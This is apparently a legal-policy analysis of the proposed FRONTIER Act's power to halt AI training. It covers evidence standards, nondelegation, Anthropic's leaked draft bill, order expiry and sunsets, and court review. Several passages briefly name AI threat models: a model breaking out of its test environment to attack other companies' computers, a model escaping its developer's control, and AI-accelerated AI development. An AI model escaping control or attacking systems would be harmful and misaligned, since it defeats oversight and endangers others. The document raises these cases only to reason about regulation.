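Courts have rarely questioned a President's finding of a threat under IEEPA. In 2025 the Court of International Trade ruled against the drug-trafficking tariffs because they did not "deal with" the trafficking, but it did not disturb the finding. When the Supreme Court rejected the tariffs in *Learning Resources*, it relied on the wording of the statute's grant of power. A loose danger standard therefore makes the finding hard to challenge in court, but it may lead judges to read the rest of the statute more narrowly.

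### The benzene case

The most important court decision on how much evidence an agency needs is about benzene in factory air. In 1978 OSHA, the workplace safety agency, cut the limit on benzene from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene was known to cause leukemia at high doses, and OSHA presumed that no amount of a carcinogen was safe unless someone clearly proved otherwise.

In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down OSHA's new limit on workers' exposure to benzene. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for a plurality that a workplace can be safe without being risk-free, so OSHA first had to find that the existing limit left workers with a "significant" risk. OSHA had relied on assumptions instead. Stevens and two other justices also said that OSHA had to show such a risk was more likely than not.

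OSHA had to show that a significant risk probably existed, but not that any given worker would probably get cancer. Stevens suggested that a one-in-a-thousand chance of death could well be significant and that a one-in-a-billion chance could not. The plurality did not require OSHA to have scientific certainty or to wait for deaths.

This reasoning would let the Secretary act on a fairly small chance of an AI catastrophe. Suppose the evidence makes it 60 percent likely that a model's training carries a 1 percent risk of a mass-casualty attack, and 40 percent likely that it carries none. The overall chance of an attack is 0.6 percent, but the Secretary has shown that a 1 percent risk probably exists. Whether 1 percent is "material" is a separate question, which Congress could settle by stating that a low probability is enough when the possible harm is very large.

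The Secretary could not presume that every model above the compute threshold is dangerous until its developer proves otherwise. OSHA made that mistake with carcinogens. Congress could shift the burden of proof to developers, as it did for pesticides, but it would have to do so in the statute.

OSHA's emergency rules show what can go wrong when an agency acts quickly. In May 1977 it issued an emergency limit on benzene, after a study of workers at two Ohio plants found at least five times the expected rate of leukemia. The study wrongly suggested that the workers' exposure had generally been below 15 parts per million. An appeals court blocked the rule two days before it was due to take effect. In 1984 the same court rejected an emergency rule on asbestos that OSHA expected to save 80 lives in six months. The judges were wary of a mathematical projection that outsiders had had no chance to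 criticize. Courts could object in the same way to forecasts of what an unfinished model will be able to do, which is another reason to publish the forecasting methods in advance.

### Does "imminent" suit training?

It suits some training halts. If a model in reinforcement learning has broken out of its test environment and is attacking other companies' computers, the danger is present by any definition. It is harder to apply to a run that engineers expect to produce a dangerous model in four months, which the company might release two months later.

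Read literally, the FRONTIER Act hardly requires imminence, because only the risk of harm has to be present or impending. A training run can create a risk today of an attack three years from now. On this reading, the Secretary could act early, and the exclusivity clause would cover distant dangers too.

A judge might well reject that reading, because it would make the word "imminent" add almost nothing to the law. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), a woman had spread irritating chemicals on the doorknob of her husband's lover. The chemicals literally fit the statute's definition of a chemical weapon, but the Supreme Court considered the ordinary meaning of the term and held that the law did not apply. "Imminent" ordinarily means about to happen. In mine safety cases, courts asked whether an accident was "likely to occur at any moment, but not necessarily immediately". Under that test, a developer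 with four months of training left would have a good argument that the danger was not imminent.

Congress could avoid the dispute by borrowing from the older statutes and defining a risk as imminent if the harm could reasonably be expected to occur, or to become impractical to prevent, before the Secretary could deal with it by regulation or a narrower order. The words "impractical to prevent" matter most for training. Once someone has stolen a model's weights or posted them online, a halt comes too late to prevent an attack, even if the first one is a year away.

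This definition would still not cover a danger that builds slowly, such as a series of models that each do a little more of the work of designing the next, because no single step would look like an emergency. The Mine Act deals with a similar problem by requiring action before a danger is imminent. Miners must test for methane at each working place every 20 minutes. If it reaches 1.5 percent, well below an explosive level, everyone not needed to fix the problem must leave, even if no inspector has found an imminent danger. Congress could likewise require a developer to pause training whenever a model reached a published score on a test of, say, autonomous AI research. The developer could resume once it had taken specified precautions.

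Such a rule would suit gradual dangers better than a stretched definition of "imminent". But it would depend heavily on the tests, so it should require only a short pause, and any longer halt should require a finding by the Secretary.

### How much guidance the Constitution requires

The danger standard must also supply the "intelligible principle" that the nondelegation doctrine requires. The current test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The case concerned payments that phone companies make to a federal fund, which subsidizes service for poor households, rural areas, schools and libraries. Congress set no cap on the payments and told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to collect what was "sufficient". An advocacy group argued that this gave away Congress's power to tax.

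The Court disagreed, 6–3. Justice Elena Kagan asked whether Congress had made clear the general policy and the boundaries of the agency's authority, and whether courts and the public could tell if the agency had obeyed. The word "sufficient" set both a minimum and a maximum, because the statute also described who should benefit and what kinds of service the fund could support. She rejected the argument that the statute needed a numerical limit. A law that let the FCC collect up to $5 trillion would contain a number but would hardly limit the agency.

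Kagan also repeated that Congress must give an agency more guidance when the agency's action will "affect the entire national economy" than when it settles a narrow technical point. A firm-specific halt falls between those extremes, and a sector-wide halt is close to the economy-wide end.

The FRONTIER Act gives more than enough guidance for a firm-specific halt. It specifies the harm to prevent, how a model must cause it, and how soon the danger must be: imminent. The written finding lets a court check the Secretary's work. The drug law that the Court upheld in *Touby* gave less guidance. The FRONTIER Act's numerical thresholds help because they exclude lesser harms, but they would not save a statute that let the Secretary halt any model he thought might someday cause harm above them.

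Congress should require more before a sector-wide halt. It could require the Secretary to identify the practice that makes the whole class dangerous, explain why orders against individual companies would not work, and consider the halt's costs. Section 8 of the current bill does not mention costs, although the bill directs outside auditors to weigh a model's benefits against its risks. In the benzene case, Justice Lewis Powell thought OSHA also had to show a reasonable relationship between costs and benefits. Requiring the Secretary to consider costs would give the Secretary more to prove, but a court would have less reason to think the power unlimited.

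Justice Neil Gorsuch and the two justices who joined his dissent in the FCC case, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, would demand more. Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined Kagan's opinion but added that limits on agencies' power to interpret statutes had eased many of the concerns about broad delegations. He also thought the nondelegation doctrine, like the major questions doctrine, should matter less in national security cases, which might help a halt aimed at foreign theft of model weights survive in court.

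Congress must put the limits in the statute itself. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Loper Surfaces in FCC v. Consumers' Research* points out that Justice Kagan read the FCC's powers more narrowly than the dissent did, which reduced the constitutional problem. A court can narrow a statute this way, but the Supreme Court said in *Whitman v. American Trucking* (2001) that an agency cannot cure an unlawful delegation by choosing to use its power modestly.

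### "As determined by the Secretary"

Because *Loper Bright* ended deference to an agency's reading of ambiguous words, a drafter might write that the Secretary may halt training that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, "as determined by the Secretary". That phrase could let the Secretary, rather than a judge, decide some questions. If experts disagreed about whether a danger six months away was imminent, a court would ask whether the Secretary's answer was reasonable and would be less likely to substitute its own.

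A developer would argue for a narrow reading of the phrase, which might mean only that the Secretary, and not some other official, makes the finding. An express power to define "material" and "impending" by regulation would be clearer. The FRONTIER Act does not grant that power, because neither word is on its list of subjects for rulemaking.

Wording of this kind would not let the Secretary treat 40 expected deaths as more than 50, or add a fourth way for a model to cause a catastrophe. A court would still decide whether the Secretary had considered the evidence and explained the decision, unless Congress removed that review too.

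It would be a mistake for a halt statute to copy the stronger wording of the statute in *Webster v. Doe* (1988), which let the director of the CIA dismiss an employee whenever he "shall deem" it necessary or advisable. The Court held that judges could not review such a dismissal under the ordinary rules for agencies, though they could still hear constitutional claims. But the CIA was managing its own staff, while a halt would stop a private company from training AI. And the more the statute leaves to the Secretary's opinion, the easier it is to argue that Congress supplied no principle for the Secretary to follow. It would be better for Congress to define the kinds and amounts of harm that justify a halt, and let the Secretary judge how likely and how near that harm is.

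### Who should make the finding

If Congress names the President to make the finding, a court will have less to review. Massachusetts lost a House seat after the 1990 census because the Commerce Department counted federal employees overseas in their home states. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the President had taken the final action and that he is not an "agency" under the Administrative Procedure Act, so the state could not challenge the decision as arbitrary. A developer could still argue that a President had violated the Constitution or, like the importers in *Learning Resources*, that he had no statutory power to act. It would have a much harder time arguing that he had misread the test results.

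Letting the President order a halt without ordinary agency review may appeal to a government that wants to act quickly, but it would also remove the check that makes a finding of danger credible. Some judges might respond by reading the power narrowly. Congress could name the President and expressly allow that review, but naming a cabinet secretary is simpler. The secretary has technical staff, must explain the decision, and answers to the President anyway.

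Developers have reason to worry that findings will be politically motivated. The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and District Judge Rita Lin blocked the label. According to Axios' *AI+ Government*, she wrote that the statute did not support the "Orwellian notion" of branding a company a potential adversary for disagreeing with the government.

Congress could once have given this decision to an independent commission whose members the President couldn't dismiss without cause. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ended that protection for the Federal Trade Commission in *Trump v. Slaughter*, by a vote of 6–3, and overruled the 1935 precedent that had allowed it. The same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, it upheld protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of that institution's distinct history, which a new AI commission would lack. *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause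 Removal Protections* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) concludes that Congress probably can't protect members of any similar commission that exercises executive power. The Court described carrying out a congressional mandate against private parties as executive power, and this description covers a halt order.

Congress can still shape how a commission decides. It could require a quorum, or a supermajority that includes at least one member from the minority party. A President could dismiss a member who voted against the President's wishes, but would then need the Senate to confirm a replacement. These requirements would slow decisions, which is a serious drawback in an emergency.

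The FRONTIER Act gives the decision to the Secretary, who must consult the new Under Secretary for AI Security but does not need that official's agreement. Requiring agreement would add little independence, since the Secretary appoints the Under Secretary. It would be more useful to require the Under Secretary to send the court a written technical opinion. The Secretary could overrule the opinion but would have to explain why.

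### The case for a high bar

Anthropic has proposed taking the decision away from the executive branch. Politico published a leaked draft of the company's bill on October 16. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft would let the government block a model's release or use only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The harm would have to be more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control.

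Those amounts match the FRONTIER Act's. The main difference is that under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to bring its evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide every question "without deference" to the department. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary's order takes effect first, and the developer has to get it lifted.

There is a reasonable case for Anthropic's approach. The June directive took two models away from every customer before anyone outside the government had examined the evidence. A company can lose its lead over competitors because of a wrongful halt, and winning in court later would not restore it. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* supports a power to block dangerous deployments but calls for safeguards against "overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power". An independent judge is a strong safeguard, and a judge's order would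 be harder to dismiss as political.

The critics think the draft protects developers at the public's expense. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) reports an objection from Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, that the draft would require the judge to consider the harm a blocking order might do to the developer, its users and the public, but doesn't mention the harm of leaving the model alone. Hashim also quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic fears enforcement against itself more than a government too weak to enforce rules on everyone.

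Arithmetic supports part of the criticism. Suppose a halt would cost $2 billion and prevent an attack that would do $200 billion of damage. The halt is worth its cost if the chance of the attack is above 1 percent. A judge who insisted that an attack be more likely than not would reject many worthwhile orders. The reply is that nobody can reliably tell a 1 percent chance from a 0.1 percent chance for a new kind of model, so a rule that allowed halts at 1 percent might allow them whenever an official was worried. The benzene plurality's approach is a workable compromise because it requires proof of a serious risk but not proof that the harm will happen.

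The draft would be a particularly poor basis for a training halt. In the published descriptions, the power to block covers a model's release or use. The draft would also bar every other department and agency from suspending a model's "development, deployment or internal use", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). If the final wording follows those descriptions, the bill would prevent other agencies from halting training without authorizing any agency to do so. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic's June framework named AI-accelerated AI development as a fourth catastrophic risk, but the October draft does not list it among the grounds for blocking a model.

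Anthropic has told lawmakers it will rewrite the part of the draft that overrides state laws. It could also answer Calvin's objection by adding a sentence that directs the judge to weigh the harm that might follow if the court refused the order. Delay is harder to fix, since even a fast court needs time to hear technical evidence. Congress could let the Secretary halt a training run for a few days on adequate evidence and require a judge's approval for a longer halt.

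## How long should a halt last, and what must Congress be told?

A first order should last only weeks, because the government will often issue it before it knows much. A longer halt should require new evidence at regular intervals, and a halt across the whole industry should end after a few months unless Congress votes to continue it. To arrange this, a statute needs to set when an order expires, when the government may renew it, and when the power itself ends unless Congress renews it, which is called a sunset. The FRONTIER Act has the first two provisions but no sunset.

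### Expiry and renewal under the FRONTIER Act

In the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a provisional order lapses no later than 45 days after the developer receives it. To continue the halt, the Secretary of Commerce must issue a final order before then. If the Secretary does not, a second provisional order against similar work requires "materially different" facts.

A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary may renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but every renewal requires a new written finding based on the facts at that date. A two-year halt would take a provisional order, a final order and at least seven renewals.

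The Secretary must also lift an order early, in whole or in part, if the developer meets the order's conditions for rescission or if lifting it would not create an imminent catastrophic risk. Suppose the Secretary stops a run because the model's weights could be stolen, and the developer moves the run to a secure data center three weeks later. The halt should then end, even if two months remain on the order.

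Developers could challenge the renewal clause because it requires the Secretary to find that development of the model "presents" an imminent catastrophic risk. By the time a halt is up for renewal, training has been stopped for months, and a stopped run may present hardly any risk. A final order has the same problem, because it can only follow a provisional order that is still in force. The rescission clause avoids this problem because its test is what would happen if the Secretary lifted the order. A court would probably read the renewal clause the same way, since otherwise the Secretary could never renew a halt that was working. Congress should still change the wording to allow renewal if development would present such a risk once resumed.

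### What happened under older limits

| Law | First limit | What it takes to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Taft-Hartley Act (1947) | 80 days | A new act of Congress |
| D.C. Home Rule Act (1973) | 30 days | A new act of Congress |
| Trade Act, section 122 (1974) | 150 days | A new act of Congress |
| National Emergencies Act (1976) | 1 year | A notice from the President |
| FRONTIER Act, final order | 90 days | A new finding by the Secretary |

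Under the Taft-Hartley Act's 80-day schedule, a board has 60 days after a court forbids a strike to report on the employers' last offer. The National Labor Relations Board then has 15 days to hold a workers' vote on that offer and 5 days to certify the result. The court must then lift the injunction, even if the two sides have not settled.

President Eisenhower used this procedure in 1959 against a strike by about half a million steelworkers. In *United Steelworkers v. United States*, the Supreme Court upheld the injunction 8–1, relying on evidence that the strike was holding up steel for missiles and other weapons. The union argued that reopening a few mills would meet the military's needs. The Court replied that the act did not require the government to work out such a plan or to prove that none was possible. The steel companies and the union settled in January 1960, about three weeks before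 the injunction was due to end. Truman had ignored the statutory procedure in a steel dispute in 1952 and lost in court.

West Coast dockworkers struck in 1971, went back to work under an 80-day injunction, and struck again in January 1972 after it expired without a settlement. The two sides reached a deal only as Congress was finishing a law to impose arbitration.

Section 122 of the Trade Act lets the President impose an import surcharge of up to 15 percent for 150 days to deal with serious balance-of-payments problems. President Trump used it for the first time on February 20, 2026, the day he lost *Learning Resources*. The section does not specify whether a President may let a surcharge lapse and proclaim a new one the next day, which would leave the 150-day limit with little effect. The FRONTIER Act avoids a similar problem by restricting repeat provisional orders.

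The Home Rule Act lets a President take control of the police in Washington, D.C., for up to 30 days unless Congress extends the period. Trump took control in August 2025, Congress did not extend it, and his control ended in September. National Guard troops stayed in the city under other powers. An expiry date is therefore more effective when an exclusivity clause stops the government from continuing the same action under another law.

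The National Emergencies Act has the weakest limit of the five. An emergency ends after a year unless the President publishes a notice continuing it, which he can do without new evidence or a vote. In December 2025 the President extended a drug-trafficking emergency that dates from 2021, according to PolicyRisk's *President Extends Permanent Drug War Emergency Powers Again* (2025). In September 2025 he extended one over northern Ethiopia, although a peace agreement had ended the war there in 2022, according to PolicyRisk's *President Extends Anti-Terrorism Emergency Measures for 2026*.

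### How *Chadha* changed the odds

Congress once had an easier way to stop an executive action. Many statutes that granted a power also let one or both houses cancel any use of it by a resolution that never went to the President.

Jagdish Rai Chadha, a student from Kenya, had overstayed his visa, and an immigration judge let him remain in the United States. The House of Representatives used a legislative veto to reverse that decision. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that the House's vote had no legal force. To change someone's legal rights, Congress must pass a measure in both houses and present it to the President, who can veto it.

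The National Emergencies Act originally let the two houses end an emergency without the President. After *Chadha*, Congress amended it to require a joint resolution, which the President can veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so if everyone votes, a President can keep an emergency going with the support of 34 senators or 146 representatives. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency that Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. He vetoed the resolution, and the House's 248–181 vote to override fell well short of two-thirds. Congress has ended one emergency by joint resolution, the COVID-19 emergency in 2023, and President Biden signed that resolution.

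A halt statute would have the same weakness if it let an order run until Congress disapproved, because a President who wanted the halt could nearly always keep it in place.

Congress can put the burden on the halt's supporters by providing that an order lapses unless a new law continues it. Supporters then need a majority in both houses, and either house can end the halt by doing nothing. This gives each house much of the power it lost in *Chadha*, and it is constitutional because the order ends on a date that Congress and the President already wrote into law. The *Chadha* majority approved of "durational limits on authorizations and formal reporting requirements". Congress set a similar limit as early as 1794, in an act under which any embargo that President Washington imposed would have ended 15 days after Congress next met.

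The War Powers Resolution of 1973, which generally gives a President 60 days to use force without Congress's approval, shows how a time limit can fail. In 2011 the Obama administration continued its air campaign in Libya past the deadline, arguing that the operation did not amount to "hostilities". Courts have been unwilling to settle such disputes. A time limit on a halt order would be easier to enforce, because the developer could resume training once the order lapsed, and the government could punish the developer only by persuading a court that the order was still in force.

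### Making sure there is a vote

If an order depends on Congress's approval, its supporters need a real chance to get a vote. A committee can normally sit on a bill indefinitely, and in the Senate it usually takes 60 votes to end debate. Fast-track procedures remove these obstacles for one specified kind of resolution. A typical version does the following:

- fixes the resolution's wording in advance and bans amendments
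- takes the resolution away from a committee that has not acted by a deadline
- limits debate, so that a simple majority of the Senate can pass it
- requires a final vote by a set day

Either house can override these procedures, because the Constitution lets each house make its own rules. The National Emergencies Act gives a committee 15 calendar days to report a resolution to end an emergency. In March 2025 the House adopted a rule that the remaining days of that year's session would not count as calendar days for resolutions to end the emergencies behind some of Trump's tariffs. The 15 days could not run out, so members could not force a vote.

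That maneuver protected the President because the emergencies continued in the meantime. Under an approval rule, the same maneuver would end the halt. Neither result depends on what most members think about the danger, and a developer would have a strong incentive to lobby the leaders of one house to delay the vote. The statute should also count days when Congress is in recess, since excluding them could add more than a month to a halt. The Constitution already lets the President call Congress back.

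Congressional approval suits a sector-wide halt much better than a firm-specific one. Whether to stop a whole industry is a policy choice Congress can reasonably be expected to make, and the evidence will mostly concern a shared training method. A halt at one company may depend on its security logs or classified test results, which most members could not study properly in a few weeks. A law that kept one named company closed would also invite the objection that Congress was punishing it without a trial.

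A reasonable design would let the Secretary renew firm-specific orders by making new findings, but require a vote of Congress to extend a sector-wide halt. If Congress kept the FRONTIER Act's periods of 45 and 90 days for a sector-wide halt, the halt could last at most 135 days without a vote. That limit is longer than the one on a Taft-Hartley injunction and slightly shorter than the one on a section 122 surcharge.

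### Do time limits help in court?

They probably do, though less than clear wording does. As *Learning Resources* suggests, they are evidence that Congress weighed the power before granting it.

Two older cases on rent control in Washington, D.C., support the point more directly. In 1919, during a housing shortage after the First World War, Congress limited rents and evictions for two years. The Supreme Court upheld the law 5–4 in *Block v. Hirsh* (1921). Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a time limit may justify a law "that could not be upheld as a permanent change". Congress then extended the law twice. In *Chastleton Corp. v. Sinclair* (1924), Holmes wrote that a law that depends on an emergency may cease to operate when the emergency ends. The Court sent the case back for evidence on whether the shortage continued.

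These cases were about property rights, not vague grants of power, and today's Court reviews economic laws differently. The Court also blocked two of the pandemic programs even though they had time limits. The CDC's last eviction ban was due to end after two months, and OSHA by law had six months to replace its workplace vaccine rule, which was an emergency standard. The Court thought Congress had not granted the power for either program. A time limit can make a clear grant of power look deliberate, but Congress still has to make the grant.

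### Waiting out the order

One objection to a short time limit is that a developer can stop work, change nothing and resume when the order lapses. The dockworkers similarly resumed their strike in 1972 after the injunction against it expired.

The tactic would be expensive, since a cluster of 100,000 chips at $3 per chip-hour costs $7.2 million a day, or about $970 million over 135 days. A developer could recover some of that by using the chips to serve customers, but its competitors would gain more than four months. The tactic would also usually fail under the FRONTIER Act, because the Secretary could easily make a fresh finding if the danger came from the model and the developer had done nothing about it.

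A developer can more easily wait out a provisional order. The Secretary has 45 days to turn a preliminary determination into a full finding, and much of the evidence is on the developer's computers. A developer that answered slowly might still be arguing about access when the order lapsed, and Section 8 does not extend the deadline when this happens. Congress could add a day for each day that a developer withheld information the Secretary had lawfully demanded, up to perhaps 30 days. The developer could dispute the count in court.

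### Renewal without end

The opposite objection is that a 90-day limit hardly matters if the Secretary can renew the order forever. Experience with national emergencies supports this. Officials who have declared a danger rarely want to say it is over, because they will take the blame if something then goes wrong.

The FRONTIER Act sets stricter requirements for renewal than the National Emergencies Act does. The Secretary must make a new finding from current facts, publish the renewal and send it to Congress, and the developer can challenge each renewal in court as if it were a new final order. But the Secretary could copy most of the last finding, and a judge reading the fifth version might see no obvious reason to treat it differently from the first. Congress could prevent some of this by requiring the Secretary to explain in every renewal what the developer has fixed since the last one,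 what danger remains, and why a narrower restriction would not address it.

A halt could also last longer than necessary if it blocks the work needed to lift it. The developer may need to run the model, or even train it further, to show that a new safeguard works, and it can't do that if the order suspends all development and internal use. Section 8 lets the Secretary suspend part of a developer's activity rather than all of it, so an order could allow supervised safety testing. It would be better to make that exception automatic unless the Secretary finds that the testing is too dangerous.

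Even with these changes, a firm-specific halt could last for years if the Secretary kept making plausible findings. Congress could limit the halt to one year, after which only a new law could extend it. The argument for this limit is that after a year the danger is no longer an emergency, and Congress has had time to write ordinary rules for it. But if Congress had not acted by then, training could resume on a model that the Secretary still had good reason to think dangerous. A less risky alternative is to require stronger evidence to continue the halt after the first year.

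### When the power itself should end

The July text has no sunset for section 8, and the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan mentions none. The Great American AI Act, the longer draft from which the bill came, had a three-year sunset for all its provisions on CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, according to the Cato Institute. The testing program in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, Congress Docket reports. According to the text published by Congress.wiki, that bill also gives the Energy Secretary 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, so members would have a proposal to consider years before the program ended.

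A sunset's legal benefit grows with time, because Congress must re-enact the halt power to keep it. Kavanaugh distrusts new uses of old statutes, but a power re-enacted two years earlier would be hard to dismiss as outdated. The sunset would also make Congress revisit definitions that AI research may have made obsolete.

Congress could let the halt power lapse by accident. In July 2023 the House voted 409–1 to extend a federal program that protected high-risk chemical plants from terrorists, but one senator blocked quick passage in the Senate, and the program expired. A fast-track procedure for renewing the halt power would reduce that risk. A three-year sunset is probably too short for these bills, and five years would be more sensible. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. But most other measures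 would not take effect for 18 months, so a three-year sunset counted from enactment would give Congress only 18 months of experience with the full system.

The statute should provide that an order in force on the sunset date continues until its own expiry. Otherwise, a developer could resume a dangerous run as soon as the power to order halts expired. The exclusivity clause must end on the same day as that power. If the clause remained in force, federal law would provide no way to order a halt on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk and would still forbid every other route to one.

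### What Congress would learn

Members of Congress had to write to the Commerce Secretary to ask for the basis of the June directive to Anthropic. The FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary to send each order, the reasons for it and any technical assessment to the House and Senate judiciary committees, the Senate Commerce Committee and the House Energy and Commerce Committee within three days of issuing or renewing the order. Secret material would go in a classified annex. The Secretary would also have to tell the committees within seven days when an order ended or a court limited it, and report at least twice a year on every order, hearing and lawsuit.

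During a provisional order, those committees might be the only people outside the government and the company who knew about the halt. The bill requires the Secretary to publish final orders, renewals and rescissions, but not provisional orders. Secrecy may be justified for a few days if an announcement would reveal a weakness to attackers, but it is harder to defend for 45 days. Congress could require a short public notice within a week that named the developer and left out technical details.

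The reports also need not include an estimate of the halt's cost or a list of the developer's failed requests to lift it, although both would help Congress decide whether to continue a long halt. The intelligence committees are not among the listed recipients, even though evidence about foreign theft of weights would often come from the agencies they oversee.

The bill also attaches no consequence to a late report. Canceling the order whenever a report is late would be too harsh, since a clerical mistake could allow a dangerous run to restart. Congress could instead bar the Secretary from renewing any order until the reports on it are complete. The statute should also say that Congress's silence after a report does not count as approval. The Supreme Court did not accept Congress's silence about Truman's steel seizure as authority for it.

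## Which court should review a halt, how fast and on what evidence?

A federal judge in Washington should review a halt, and the developer should be able to reach that judge within about two weeks. The FRONTIER Act would send cases to a sensible court, but too late. A developer's first hearing would be held within the Commerce Department, and apart from some constitutional claims, no judge could act until the Secretary issued a final order, which could be as late as day 45. Supreme Court precedent lets the government stop a dangerous activity first and hold a hearing afterward, but it gives much less support for delaying court review that long.

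### The calendar

Suppose the developer requests a hearing on the last possible day and the Secretary uses all the time available. Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the halt would run like this:

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to rule on that request |
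| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| 55 | The court must have set a schedule, if the developer sued on day 45 |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

A developer can shorten the provisional order by requesting a hearing sooner, because the order also lapses seven days after the Secretary rules. If the developer requests a hearing on day 1, the Secretary rules by day 31 and the order lapses by day 38. If the developer skips the hearing, the Secretary can issue a final order from day 11, which would let the developer go to court a month earlier. A developer that expected a judge to be more sympathetic than the department might prefer that, but it could not make the Secretary issue the order.

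The bill does not specify what happens if the developer wins the hearing. The Secretary may set the order aside but apparently doesn't have to, so the halt could continue for another seven days. The Secretary could also issue a final order, since the bill requires only that the department has ruled, not that it has ruled in its own favor. A court would very likely strike down a final order that contradicted the department's ruling on the same evidence. Congress should still add that a ruling for the developer ends the halt immediately.

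Some of these dates may change. Rep. Lori Trahan released a summary of her revised bill on November 19 and promised the full text later, Targeted News Service reported.

### Halting first and holding a hearing later

Due process usually entitles a company to notice and a hearing before the government takes away something valuable, but emergencies are an old exception. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), city inspectors demanded 47 barrels of poultry that they considered rotten. When the warehouse refused, the city blocked its deliveries. The Supreme Court held that a city could seize and destroy bad food without a hearing, because the owner could sue for damages afterward and prove that the food had been wholesome. A developer wrongly halted under the FRONTIER Act can get the order lifted, but the bill gives it no claim to damages for the time it lost.

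*Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) is a closer precedent. The Court upheld a federal law that let inspectors order an immediate stop to strip mining that put the public in imminent danger. A mining company could ask for temporary relief, the department had to answer within five days, and the company could then go to court. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer's fastest option is to ask the Secretary to rescind the order, which takes up to 14 days, and the developer can't challenge a refusal in court while the order is provisional.

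Courts decide how much process a person is due using a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). They weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and how far extra procedure would reduce it, and the government's interest. George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits without a prior hearing, and the Supreme Court ruled against him partly because he would receive the missed payments if he won later.

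A halted developer has more to lose and cannot expect back pay. Leaving a cluster of 100,000 chips idle for 45 days would cost $324 million at the rate used earlier, $7.2 million a day. The risk of a mistake is also considerable, since the Secretary may issue a provisional order without a technical assessment. On day 0, the government's interest in preventing mass deaths outweighs both the developer's losses and the risk of a mistake. By day 20, the government has a weaker argument for delaying a hearing, because training has already stopped and a hearing would not restart it.

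Cases about suspended licenses and jobs give some idea of how long the government can take to rule on a suspension it has already imposed. New York suspended John Barchi, a harness-racing trainer, for 15 days after his horse tested positive for a drug. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the Court accepted the immediate suspension but not the lack of a prompt hearing afterward. State law set no deadline for the hearing and gave officials 30 days after it to decide, so Barchi could have served his whole suspension before anyone ruled. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Court let bank regulators take up to 90 days to rule on a bank president they had suspended. A grand jury had already indicted him, which provided some independent assurance that the regulators had a case.

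A ruling on day 40 of a 45-day halt is uncomfortably close to Barchi's situation, and no grand jury or other outsider would have looked at the evidence before then. The bill would probably survive a general challenge, because the developer gets a ruling before the order ends and the danger is much graver than horse doping. But a developer kept waiting until day 40 would have a decent argument. Congress could remove most of this risk by requiring a ruling within 10 days.

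### What evidence the developer sees

At the hearing, the Secretary has the burden of showing that adequate evidence supports the order. The Secretary may choose the hearing officer, so the department judges its own decision. This arrangement is constitutional in itself. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the Supreme Court allowed a state medical board to investigate a doctor and then hold a hearing on the charges.

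But the bill never says that the hearing must be "on the record". That phrase normally triggers the formal hearing rules of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general law on how agencies make decisions and how courts review them. Those rules let a company cross-examine witnesses where it needs to, and they keep the staff who built the case from deciding it. A full formal hearing might not fit into 10 days, so Congress could instead require the two protections that matter most here: cross-examination of the department's technical experts and a hearing officer who took no part in preparing the order.

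The leading case on secret evidence is *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014). Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon near restricted Navy airspace. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) objected, and President Obama ordered the company to sell. The statute barred courts from reviewing the President's decision, but the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that Ralls could still bring a due process claim. The government had to tell the company what it planned to do, show it the unclassified evidence and let it respond, but did not have to reveal classified information.

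The FRONTIER Act entitles developers to see more of the evidence than *Ralls* does, perhaps by accident. It requires the Secretary to hand over "all information on which the Secretary relied", with no exception for classified material. If American intelligence intercepted messages about a foreign plan to steal a model's weights, the Secretary would, on a literal reading, have to either show the developer the messages or leave them out of the case. The same clause would cover a rival's trade secrets if the Secretary had compared the two companies' models.

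Congress could require the Secretary to give the developer all the unclassified evidence and a summary of the rest, let lawyers with security clearances see more, and let the judge read the classified material privately. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act already allows judges to read such material privately. The developer would still be at a disadvantage, because its engineers are best able to spot a technical error and many of them have no clearance. Congress could sensibly bar any final order that the unclassified evidence could not support on its own, unless the judge found that even a summary would endanger someone's life or an intelligence source.

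### Provisional orders that never reach a judge

Courts normally review only final agency action, meaning a decision that completes an agency's process and has legal consequences. An order that stops a billion-dollar training run might well count as final, so section 8(k) specifies that a provisional order is not. It also bars every court from reviewing or suspending a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one, after which a court may review both.

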